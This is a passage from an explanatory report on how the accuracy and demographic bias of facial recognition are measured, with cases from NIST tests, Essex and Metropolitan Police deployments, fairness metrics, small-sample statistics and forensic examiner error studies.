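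False negatives varied more with how the photographs were taken. On mugshots taken with standard equipment, Black and White Americans had the lowest false negative rates. On photographs taken hurriedly at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates. A camera that underexposes dark skin can produce a gap in false negatives even if the matching software introduces none.

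Grother and colleagues also criticised how other researchers measured the gaps. Many had set a separate threshold for each group to equalise false positive rates, then compared false negative rates. Real systems use one threshold for everybody, so this method hides the gap in false positive rates, which is the larger of the two.

The industry instead emphasized the report's finding that some highly accurate search programs had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the American technology think tank ITIF, made this its main point and added that most programs missed Black men less often than White men. The Idemia software supports this argument, at least for good photographs, because it made no errors on any group in the British test at a well-chosen threshold.

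Even a small false match rate (FMR) can produce frequent errors because, as NIST points out, the chance that a search returns a false match grows with the number of people enrolled. With 1,000 people from the same group enrolled, an FMR of 0.1% gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 63%, and an FMR of 0.01% gives 10%. This weakens the argument in the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, which gives an example with those same FMRs, 0.1% for Black women and 0.01% for White men, and describes both as tiny. The trade body also expects the least accurate programs to stay off the market, but the Cognitec software, which had a hundredfold gap between Black and White volunteers at a match threshold of 0.80, was running searches on Britain's national database in October 2025.

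The current results from NIST cover searches of 727,975 border photographs of about 350,000 people from four regions. NIST set each program's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women outside the gallery return a match. For one program, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. Part of this difference arises because the gallery holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women. Adjusting for that leaves a factor of about 60 due to the software. The FPIR for West African women was 19 times that for East European women even though the gallery holds far fewer West African women, so the gap per comparison is about fiftyfold. With another program, no group's FPIR was more than three times the rate for East European women.

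One program's error rates can vary just as widely in one-to-one comparisons. The guide shows a program that, at a single threshold, mistook one Nigerian woman over 65 for another about once in 72 comparisons, and one Polish man aged 20 to 35 for another about once in 16,000.

In its summary, NIST describes the leading programs as very accurate but says their error rates still generally differ between demographic groups. It credits some developers with reducing these differences since 2019. NIST also found that search programs that keep the false positive identification rate (FPIR) steady in larger galleries vary less between groups. The think tank was right that large gaps are avoidable, but a buyer can't assume that the program on offer avoids them just because the best ones do.

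### Recognising a face and guessing a person's sex

Critics often support claims about identification systems with studies of gender classification, a different technology that labels the person in a single photograph as a man or a woman. Two well-known studies found that gender classification programs did badly on Black women. Grother and colleagues object that people cite these results against face recognition, which the studies did not test. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* identifies work by Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, as part of this research.

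The objection is correct. A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, has no gallery, and cannot misidentify one person as another. Its error rate on Black women is neither an FPIR nor an FNIR, and nobody can convert it into either. The highest FPIR in the British test was among Black women, so the critics' suspicion was reasonable, but evidence for it has to come from searches.

### Who suffers from each error

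In a retrospective search, a false match harms someone in the gallery, who may become a suspect because their old custody photograph appears in the results. The National Physical Laboratory observes that the unknown person in the probe image is not directly affected. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests from false matches in the United States by March 2026. In one of them, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the surveillance footage was not.

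When a live camera produces a false match, the passer-by, whose image is the probe, suffers the consequences, and the enrolled person usually never hears of it. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used live recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted or banned customers because of false alerts. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the regulators noted more false positives in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

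The harm from a miss depends on the purpose of the search. At 0.90, the British software missed one in six of the Black men who were in the gallery. Such a miss benefits a burglar at his victims' expense, but if the search is for a missing person or to identify a body, it harms the man or his family. A report that says a group has "worse accuracy" without naming the error leaves unclear whether the group's members suffer or benefit.

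When police search without a threshold, a list of 50 candidates contains 50 candidates whoever the probe shows, so the FPIR is the same for every group. Grother and colleagues argue that differences in false positives therefore don't matter in these searches. But the National Physical Laboratory found that some groups came first on the lists more often than others. With equal numbers of probes and enrolled images from each group, Black women made up 20% of the top candidates and White men 13%. The gap is much smaller than with a threshold, but the people on those lists still run unequal risks.

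### Equal error rates and equal PPV

A public authority might require a live system to have the same TPIR and FPIR for every group, and also require its alerts to be equally likely to be correct for every group. Both requirements sound fair, but in general no imperfect system can meet both.

Suppose the TPIR is 90% and the FPIR is 0.1% for two groups, and 100,000 people from each walk past the cameras. The watchlist includes 1 in 100 people in group A and 1 in 1,000 in group B.

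| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | 99 | 100 |
| PPV | 90% | 47% |

The likelihood ratio is 900 in both groups, so unequal odds before the match remain unequal after it. The odds after a match are equal only if the groups have equal base rates or the system makes no false matches.

To equalise the PPVs, the operator could apply a stricter threshold to group B. Group B's FPIR would have to fall to about 0.01%, and the system would miss more of the wanted people in that group. The operator would also need to know each passer-by's group to choose the threshold. Alternatively, the operator could let group A's FPIR rise to about 1%. Both PPVs would then be about 47%, and an innocent member of group A would be ten times as likely to trigger a false alert as an innocent member of group B. If group A's base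 rate is high because the police have put more of its members on the watchlist, equalising the PPVs would leave innocent members of group A with a higher risk of false alerts than innocent members of group B because of that decision.

Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, place this conflict among several incompatible definitions of fairness in the wider literature. They doubt that either standard suits face recognition, because it is often hard to establish who is in a picture without relying on the software. This is a real obstacle on the street, but testers can easily measure error rates by group in a laboratory with known volunteers.

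Requiring equal false positive identification rates (FPIRs) across groups is the better way to protect passers-by, who are owed the same low risk of a false alert regardless of police suspicions about their neighbours. Officers still need the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, to judge how much an alert justifies. It should be given by group if it differs.

### Summing up a gap in one number

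After breaking an average error rate down by group, testers often want to combine the group rates into a single score again. The simplest options are the worst group's rate, the difference between the highest and lowest rates, and the ratio between them. ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), the international standard on the subject, uses false match rates of 1% and 3% as an example. The difference is two percentage points, and the ratio is three.

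For three or more groups, the standard uses two measures. One is the highest rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In the version that Howard and colleagues use, a Gini of 0 means equal rates and 1 means one group has all the errors. The table shows both measures for the British FPIRs for Asian, Black and White volunteers.

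| Threshold | Worst group | Difference, in points | Ratio | Worst / geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.6 | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 5.5 | About 140 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 21.3 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 39.4 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

As the threshold falls, the system looks fairer by the measures in the last three columns, but false matches increase for every group. With no threshold, every group would have the same false match rate, 100%. An operator could therefore comply with a rule that limited only the ratio or the Gini by making the system worse.

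Ratios also become unstable when errors are rare. The 0.04% for White volunteers comes from about one false match, so a second would have halved the ratio of 140. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST worried a program with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for another could look worse than a program with high rates for both.

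Subtracting one group's error rate from another's can hide gaps in false matches. Howard and colleagues tested a proposed score on 126 programs. The score starts at 1 and subtracts a weighted sum of the largest differences between groups in false match rate and miss rate. More than 95% of the scores fell between 0.9 and 1. Because false match rates are so much smaller than miss rates, a gap in false matches hardly affected the score unless it received over 99% of the weight. A score based on ratios did reflect those gaps, but it had no upper limit and could not be calculated when a group had no errors.

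The researchers prefer a score based on the Gini coefficient, but they acknowledge that someone could cheat it by merging groups. Three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors have a Gini of 0.25. Merging the first two leaves two groups with 10 errors each, and the Gini falls to zero. Combining groups also hides a difference in the British results, where an evaluator who looked only at the 5.5% rate for Black volunteers would not know that nearly all of the problem was among women.

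Of these measures, the worst group's error rate is the hardest to game by harming another group, and people in the worst group can use it to judge their own risk. It needs a margin of error, because when many small groups are compared, the highest rate is partly due to chance. The ISO/IEC standard covers this uncertainty, the sample size and the choice of threshold, as well as the summary scores. In early 2025, a few months after the standard was published, a catalogue entry already marked it for revision.

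## Test images compared with field conditions

Volunteers can make a test misleading even if they match the population in sex, age and ethnicity, because they may be easier to recognise than the people a deployed system has to identify. Medical tests have had the same problem. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why some tests that looked excellent in early studies later disappointed doctors. One was a blood test for CEA, a protein that colon cancers often release. Early researchers tried it on patients with advanced cancer and on healthy people, and it distinguished the two groups almost perfectly. It did much worse on small tumours and on patients with other diseases that raise CEA.

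This dependence on the mix of easy and hard cases is called the spectrum effect. Milder disease reduces sensitivity, whereas a lower base rate reduces PPV but leaves sensitivity unchanged. In a face search, a sharp portrait of somebody in the gallery is an easy case, like an advanced cancer, and a blurred still of the same person is a hard one, like a small tumour. A close lookalike is also a hard case, like a patient in whom another disease raises CEA.

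### What poor images do to similarity scores

Blur and low resolution remove fine detail from the whole face. A turned head hides part of it, and sunglasses cover the area around the eyes. Ageing changes the face, so a better camera doesn't help. In each case the correct person's match score falls towards the scores of strangers, which were already low and have less room to fall.

Pangelinan and colleagues tested both moderate and severe damage in their experiment with shrunken mugshots, and the results show how suddenly a fixed threshold fails as the damage increases. The table gives the share of mated searches that the software accepted when the gallery held two photographs of each of 12,926 men.

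| Probe | Threshold set on sharp images | Threshold reset for each quality | All ten versions agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Moderately blurred | 33.0% | 91.1% | 86.3% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 33.0% | 89.5% | 84.2% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | 0.9% | 64.4% | 33.0% |

The two smallest image sizes differ by about one pixel in the distance between the eyes. Resetting the threshold lets the software correctly match most of the moderately damaged probes, but it then also returns a candidate in 9% to 11% of non-mated searches, where the person is not in the database, and in 35% of those searches with the smallest probes.

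The software can accept a search and still name the wrong man. With the smallest probes and a reset threshold, the top candidate was the right person in only 66% to 84% of accepted mated searches, depending on the gallery. Even with an ideal threshold, the software would therefore have named the right man in roughly 42% to 60% of all mated searches. With 18-pixel probes and the original threshold, increasing the gallery from one photograph of each man to four raised the share of mated searches accepted from 23% to 44%.

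Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether poor images cause more or fewer false matches. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) found that blur and low resolution can significantly raise the false positive identification rate. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) degraded computer-generated faces in five ways and found that false positives peaked near the original image quality, while misses rose as the images got worse.

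The threshold probably explains most of the conflict. With a fixed threshold, a poor probe image lowers every candidate's score, including strangers' scores, and the search returns nobody. If the operator instead takes the top-ranked candidate, as in the case Bhatta and colleagues examined, the same image can put a stranger first.

Covered and turned faces cause similar losses. When Norman and colleagues gave the older FaceNet program faces with large head rotations, glasses and masks, it picked the right portrait out of six only 63% of the time. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) found that sunglasses combined with blur and low resolution cut accuracy sharply. Digitally adding sunglasses to the gallery images recovered up to 38% of the loss, presumably because the faces being compared then both had sunglasses.

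*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), a review of live recognition for Essex Police, cites European research on children and ageing. Software is more likely to miss people photographed when young if the photo is more than five years old, and it is generally much less accurate for children under 13.

Poor images also change the differences between groups. Bhatta and colleagues found that with heavy blur or low resolution, the gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African-American and Caucasian people. Cuellar and colleagues found the most errors among Black women. Pangelinan, King and Bowyer (2026) report in *When Probe and Gallery are Low Quality* that the disparities grow when both images are poor. A finding of equal error rates on sharp portraits, such as the British result for the Idemia software, may therefore not hold for stills from a shop camera.

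In most of these experiments, researchers artificially degraded good photographs, one fault at a time. This lets them attribute a change in accuracy to a particular fault, but an image from the field may be dark, blurred and taken from above at the same time.

### What Essex Police relied on

Police in Essex, a county east of London, have used Corsight's live facial recognition software since August 2024. Britain had no national standard for testing such systems, so the force asked its supplier for independent test results. Detective Superintendent Jennings, who authorises the deployments, describes two sets of results from 2022.

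In one test, NIST compared pairs of photographs at a threshold where two different White men matched in 0.1% of comparisons. The rate was 0.11% for Black women and 0.05% for White women. Jennings subtracts the White women's rate from the Black women's and reports a "bias differential" of 0.0006, the lowest of any program at the time. In a US Department of Homeland Security trial of high-traffic identity checks, the software identified 99.8% of people overall and over 99.3% in every skin tone group.

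The NIST figures are of little use for judging how accurate a camera van is. Essex watchlists hold about 2,000 images, and by the binomial formula a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 would set off a false alert for 86% of passers-by. To meet the force's own limit of one false alert in 1,000 faces, the FMR has to be about one in 2 million. NIST therefore compared the groups at a threshold far looser than any live system could use. Subtracting one group's rate from another's also made the gap look smaller than it was, since the rate for Black women was 2.2 times the rate for White women.

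Essex Police also borrowed a threshold from another product. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the force promised in an earlier assessment to use a setting of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts equal across groups. That figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC software, whose scores are not equivalent to Corsight's.

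Big Brother Watch later accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value and deploying a system it "had not even tested". The second charge is slightly overstated, because the force spent two days in July 2024 testing the system on police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. It recorded no false matches at a threshold of 45, and chose 55 for street use to be more cautious. But the test was too small to measure a rare error, and officers who know they are being tested are easy cases for the system.

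### False alerts from poor watchlist images

In October 2024 the cameras scanned 39,401 faces in Southend and raised five alerts, one of them false. The force traced the mistake to the watchlist, where somebody had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph. Staff then replayed the footage at a threshold of 40, and the system flagged four more people who looked like people on the watchlist, though the force couldn't be sure. If all four were on the list, the live system had found at most half of the wanted people who walked past.

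Three more false alerts followed between 18 and 26 August 2025. One involved an image file of only 1.9 kilobytes. Another involved a better image and scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. The third involved a large, detailed picture of a missing child, taken in profile, and scored 75.46.

Essex Police (2026) attributes the three alerts to the quality of the uploaded images "rather than an error in the algorithm". The supplier changed the settings so that the system rejects watchlist faces less than 100 pixels wide. That should keep out thumbnails, but the face in a profile picture can be wider than that. A stricter threshold would not have stopped the third alert either, unless it was so strict that the system also missed many of the right people. The force has to search for missing children with whatever pictures their families have, so any test of the system should include such images.

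### The Cambridge trial and the pause

The force had also commissioned a trial from the University of Cambridge. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past working cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. At the threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist.

The system identified men more often than women, and Black participants more often than others. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 White people on the watchlist passed the camera, it would identify about ten more of the Black people. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth quote one of the researchers, the criminologist Matt Bland, who points out that a Black offender is therefore more likely to be caught than a White one. This disparity is in correct matches, so a count of false alerts would not reveal it.

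False matches were very rare, but Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although only one in four participants was Black. Chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about 4% of the time. Jennings nevertheless says the trial found no disparity in incorrect identifications. Six errors are too few to establish or rule out a disparity.

The force stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025. Jennings links the pause first to that month's false alerts and then to the Cambridge findings, while Essex Police's *Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting* (2026) mentions only the findings. Corsight then changed its software and told the force that it had reduced the disparity.

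Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays the company's figures for the first 22 deployments: 353,000 faces, 173 alerts and no false matches. Before the pause, the force had recorded four false alerts among 2.59 million faces, so it should have expected none or one among 353,000 even if the changes had no effect.

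Correct alerts rose from about one in 7,400 faces to one in 2,000. Better software can explain only part of this more than threefold increase. If a system had been finding half of the wanted people, finding all of them would only double its correct alerts. The rest of the increase must come from different watchlists, use in places where wanted people are more common, or a change in how the system counts faces.

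### Two tests at the same threshold

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a much better result than the Cambridge trial.

| | University of Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Live cameras in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Video from London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
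| People | 188 actors | 401 volunteers, 3,988 walks past the cameras |
| Software | Corsight, as Essex then used it | Corsight Apollo 4 |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| TPIR | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black people compared with White people | About 10 points higher | About 3 points higher |

The laboratory's volunteers walked through real crowds during police deployments. However, all five days were bright and sunny, and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. Their watchlist pictures were custody-style photographs taken the same day, without glasses. A wanted person may have an old photograph on file and be walking through drizzle with their head down.

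Nobody has established which of these differences matters most. The threshold alone can't account for the gap, because the laboratory still measured a TPIR of 83.1% at a threshold of 63. The software may also have differed between the two studies. The force says the laboratory did its testing in May 2025, before the force paused its deployments and sought changes from Corsight. If that date is right, neither study measured the version now in use.

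Weather and position have some effect on the true positive identification rate. On three days in the same street, the laboratory measured rates of 84%, 91% and 85%. Across all five days the rate ranged from 84% to 93%, a slightly wider range than that between demographic groups.

The two studies agree more about race than the force's summary suggests. In both, the software recognised Black men best. The laboratory found a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 94% for Black men and 86% for White men, but reported that the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This means the test couldn't rule out chance, which doesn't contradict the Cambridge result. Part of the laboratory's gap may also have arisen because more Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest TPIR.

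The false alert rate looks lower in the field than in the laboratory. The laboratory test produced seven false alerts, all from three volunteers, with a watchlist of 180,000. The laboratory scaled this down to a rate of one in 57,000 faces for a watchlist of 1,800. At that rate, Essex should have had about 50 false alerts before the pause, but it recorded four. The three volunteers were Black or Asian, and Essex is a mostly White county, which may explain some of the difference. Poorer images of passers-by would also lower the match scores of people who aren't on the watchlist, so they can reduce false alerts while increasing missed matches.

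Essex Police has confused these results on its website. It puts the risk of a false alert below 0.2% and treats this as equivalent to less than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure fits the watchlist of 180,000, and the one in 57,000 figure fits the watchlist of 1,800.

The same confusion may have affected the choice of threshold. The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised that lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but raise the false alarm rate by 0.23 percentage points, which was not necessarily worthwhile. That increase applies to the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 images. With a watchlist of 2,000, it would be about one extra false alert per 39,000 faces. The benefit could also be larger than 1.7%, because the system in Chelmsford missed half the people it should have found,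 compared with a tenth for the laboratory's system.

Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the force to ask both teams together why their results differed. The force's later account describes advice from Taylor and from the committee, but no joint explanation from the two teams. The force kept the threshold at 55.

### Do benchmarks overstate performance?

Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), researchers at the University of Oxford, believe that this kind of gap is general. In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, they argue that accuracy figures as high as 99.95% come from images that are too clean, galleries smaller than those of some deployed systems, and people who don't represent the public. They object that the laboratory's volunteers included few teenagers and nobody under 12, although police use live recognition where children walk past.

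Their evidence for failure in the field is weaker than their criticism of the tests. They cite wrongful stops and arrests, including Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit after a search with a poor surveillance image. Such cases prove that errors happen but not how often. They also cite the early London trials, in which 8 of 42 matches were confirmed as correct. That figure is a PPV from years-old software, and it can't be compared with a benchmark's TPIR. The Cambridge trial, published after their article, supports them much better because it used the same metric as the laboratory, at the same threshold.

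NIST doesn't test only ideal portraits. Canmetin and colleagues acknowledge that webcam images now make up 14% of its dataset, though they consider these still too unlike street video. An article in Policing Insight reports that the 16 leading programs in NIST's tests miss fewer than 1% of people when false positives are held at 0.3%, and that human observers make far more mistakes at the same kind of task. These results are a good argument for using software to search a large collection of decent photographs, but a police force can't use them to predict how many wanted people its van will miss.

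Controlled tests are also the only fair way to compare products. If one company's system is tested on a sunny day and another's in the rain, nobody can tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from the software or the weather. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's system on the same 2022 video it had used for NEC's, so the faces and lighting were identical. Both systems identified about 89% of the volunteers at the thresholds used to summarise their performance. A buyer can conclude that the two systems perform about equally well on that video, but not that either would achieve 89% in Chelmsford.

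### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Specialists in biometric testing distinguish three kinds of test. One of them, the technology test, runs software on a stored set of images. Because the images stay the same, testers can repeat the test, compare products and try every threshold. The National Physical Laboratory classes its Corsight evaluation as a technology test because the software processed a recording, even though the video came from real streets. A technology test can't measure the effects of a different camera, a badly placed van or an operator who uploads thumbnails.

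A scenario test runs the complete system, with cameras, on volunteers in a setting that imitates the intended use. The testers know who everyone is, so they can count misses as well as false matches. The results depend on how closely the volunteers and the setting resemble the people and conditions the system will face. Volunteers may walk more slowly or look up more often than a fugitive would.

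An operational test measures the system in actual use, on the people it is meant for. It can show how many alerts a deployment produces and, if officers check identities, what share of the alerts are correct. It usually can't give a TPIR, because nobody records the misses. The Essex record of 353,000 faces without a false match is evidence of this kind, and a system could produce the same record whether it missed one wanted person in ten or one in two.

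The Cambridge trial combined the last two kinds by sending known people past cameras in a live deployment. Its TPIR is the most relevant figure available to Essex, but it was measured in one town, in one month, with the software of early 2025. The force would have to repeat the trial with the current software to find out whether the software changes raised that rate or narrowed the gap between groups.

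## Small samples, excluded cases and unrecorded errors

At a threshold of 0.90, the Cognitec software returned nobody in any of the 3,914 searches that the National Physical Laboratory ran for people outside the gallery. A seller could truthfully report zero false matches in nearly 4,000 attempts, whether the software never makes them or makes them too rarely for one to appear in a test of that size.

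### What zero errors can prove

If the true FPIR is p and the searches are independent, the chance that n non-mated searches in a row go right is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 1%, 3,914 clean searches would be practically impossible. At 0.01%, they would happen about two times in three. Statisticians usually draw the line at the error rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors at all. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, very nearly,

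p = 3 / n

When a test finds no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, at about three divided by the number of searches. For 3,914 searches the limit is 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,300. The test is good evidence against any higher rate, but it can't distinguish 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 2 million.

The same rule applies to claims about live systems. Sussex Police, in southern England, called their live system "100 percent" accurate after it produced 61 alerts and no false positives in three months, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Three divided by 61 is 4.9%, so up to one alert in 20 could be false in the long run. A system with London's rate of one false alert in 208 would produce 61 alerts without a mistake about three-quarters of the time, so the Sussex record is no reason to think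 that the county's system is better than London's.

### Many photographs of the same person

The 0.08% was calculated as if the 3,914 searches were independent, but the laboratory had only 401 volunteers and searched for each of them about ten times. If a woman has a lookalike in the gallery, several of her photographs will probably match that lookalike. If she has no lookalike, none of the ten will produce a false match, and the tenth adds little information after the first nine.

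In the worst case, each volunteer counts as one observation, and the limit becomes 3 divided by 401, or 0.75%. The laboratory's figures suggest that the right limit lies between this and the one for independent searches. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory reports an FPIR of 2.7% with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.5 percentage points. The standard error would be half that if all 3,914 searches were independent, so they carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, at least at that threshold.

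British police run about 300,000 retrospective searches a year. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that half of those searches are for people not in the gallery.

| What counts as one observation | Number | Highest FPIR consistent with no errors | False matches a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each search | 3,914 | 0.08% | 115 |
| As the standard error implies | about 1,000 | 0.3% | 450 |
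| Each person | 401 | 0.75% | 1,120 |

These limits apply to the laboratory's gallery of 180,000 images. If every probe had the same risk, the 0.08% limit would rise under the binomial model to about 7% on the full Police National Database, or about 10,000 searches a year that return a stranger. If the risk varies between probes, the limit starts higher but rises more slowly as the gallery grows. Measuring how much more slowly would require a test on a larger gallery.

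The limits are even weaker for each demographic group. The test included 60 Black women, so on the most cautious count, finding no false positives among them at 0.90 is consistent with an FPIR of up to 5%. At 0.80, the laboratory measured an FPIR of 9.9% for them, with a standard error of 2.6 points, which puts the true rate between about 5% and 15%.

### Eight of the ten false alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 raise the same difficulty, but it is more contentious because eight of the ten people were Black. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force's reply that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant".

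By convention, a result is statistically significant if it would have less than a 5% chance of occurring when there is no real difference. Checking the force's statement therefore requires knowing what share of false alerts Black people would receive if everyone scanned ran the same risk, which is their share of the faces scanned. Neither the BBC nor *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) quotes any comparison group or test from the force's annual report, so it is unclear what the force compared the eight with. The force probably has no direct count of how many people of each ethnicity walked past, because the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match.

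The table shows how much depends on the missing figure.

| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of 8 or more out of 10 at equal risk | Estimated risk for Black people compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5%, as among London's residents | 0.0004% | 26 times |
| 27%, as in Lewisham | 0.07% | 11 times |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6 times |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 times |

Lewisham is the borough with the largest Black share in the 2021 census. The imbalance stops being statistically significant only if Black people made up at least 49% of those scanned, or 44% under the stricter two-sided test, which also counts imbalances in the opposite direction. Garbett, a Green Party politician who wants the force to stop using the technology, counted 145 deployments in 2025 in wards with a smaller White share than the London average and 86 in the other wards. These counts make it likely that Black people were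 more than 13.5% of those scanned, but not that they were close to 50%. However, the people in a shopping street can differ a good deal from the ward's residents.

The force may have used a different comparison, such as the ethnic make-up of its watchlists or of all 2,077 alerts. A watchlist with many Black faces produces more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software treats all groups alike. Comparing the eight with the watchlist would test whether the software adds to that effect, but it would not answer the critics' question of whether Black Londoners receive more than their share of false alerts.

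The small percentages in the table also deserve some caution. People calculated them because the eight looked striking, and some group will look striking in many samples of ten. The ten alerts may also not be independent, for instance if one bad watchlist image caused two of them.

Even if the force's test was sound, "not significant" would mean only that chance could explain the imbalance. If half of those scanned were Black, the ten false alerts would be consistent with anything from a slightly lower risk of a false alert for Black people to one 39 times as high. A sample this small would usually miss a real difference. Suppose a quarter of the people scanned are Black and the system doubles their risk. At least six of the ten false alerts would have to involve Black people for the result to be significant, and that would happen only 17% of the time.

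In the laboratory test of the Metropolitan Police's software, the testers found no significant imbalance between groups at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more false matches, and Black volunteers were significantly overrepresented among them. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports an objection from Pete Fussey, the force's former independent reviewer, that the test's conclusions about 0.6 rest on "just seven false matches". The same gap may exist at 0.6 but be undetectable with so few errors. The force can fairly answer that a setting with few errors harms few people of any group.

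The absolute risks are small. If a quarter of the 3.1 million faces belonged to Black people, about one in 98,000 of those faces set off a false alert, compared with one in 1.2 million of the rest. Officers arrested none of the ten people falsely flagged, did not stop four of them and spoke to the others for less than five minutes. The relative difference between the groups could still be large, but nobody can measure it unless the force publishes an estimate of who walks past its cameras.

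### When examiners decline to answer

The rule of three requires a tester who knows the right answer to every search. Nobody has that knowledge in real forensic casework, so researchers test examiners on pairs of samples whose origin the researchers know. These studies have led to a long dispute about which answers to include when calculating an error rate.

*Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), a study for the FBI, tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. Some pairs came from the same finger. The others were similar prints from different fingers, found by searching an FBI file of 58 million people. Examiners first decided whether the print was good enough to use. If it was, they answered that the two prints came from the same finger (an identification), that the prints came from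 different fingers (an exclusion), or that they could not tell (inconclusive).

*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar test on firearms. A gun leaves marks on the cartridge cases it ejects, and examiners compare these marks to decide whether two cases came from the same gun. Each of 218 examiners received 15 sets of cases fired from pistols of the same model. In ten of the sets, the questioned case came from a different pistol than the known cases.

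The table counts only comparisons of samples from different sources, so every identification is an error. The first column shows an invented study with round numbers.

| | Invented study | FBI fingerprint study | Cartridge case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identifications | 10 | 6 | 22 |
| Exclusions | 490 | 3,622 | 1,421 |
| Inconclusive answers | 500 | 455 | 735 |
| Error rate, all comparisons | 1% | 0.15% | 1.0% |
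| Error rate, leaving out inconclusives | 2% | 0.17% | 1.5% |
| Error rate, counting inconclusives as errors | 51% | 11% | 35% |

The rules give very different results for firearms because examiners so often answered "inconclusive". *Accuracy of Comparison Decisions by Forensic Firearms Examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023), a later and larger test, had 173 examiners make 8,640 comparisons. The published false positive rates were 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. About two-thirds of the answers for bullets from different guns were inconclusive, and leaving them out would raise the bullet rate to about 2%.

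Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler, who study legal decision-making, argued in 2022 that an inconclusive answer is not an error. The samples have a true origin, but an examiner who says "I can't tell" hasn't made a false claim about it. Some prints and bullets are too damaged to compare. Counting inconclusive answers as errors would also reward examiners for guessing, and in casework a wrong guess can send somebody to prison.

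Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich, psychologists who study forensic evidence, argued in 2020 that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has made an error if other examiners can reach the right answer on the same sample. Examiners who know they are being tested can also protect their score by answering "inconclusive" on hard items. Under the usual scoring rules, an examiner who gave that answer to every item would have an error rate of zero.

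The cartridge case study gives the critics some support. Examiners answered "inconclusive" in 34% of comparisons between different guns but only 1% of comparisons involving the same gun. If damaged marks were the main cause, the two figures should be closer. But some laboratories forbid examiners to exclude a gun of the right make and model on marks alone, so those who follow the rule have to answer "inconclusive" even when they are fairly sure the guns differ. The studies can't show which examiners were following such a rule and which were protecting their scores.

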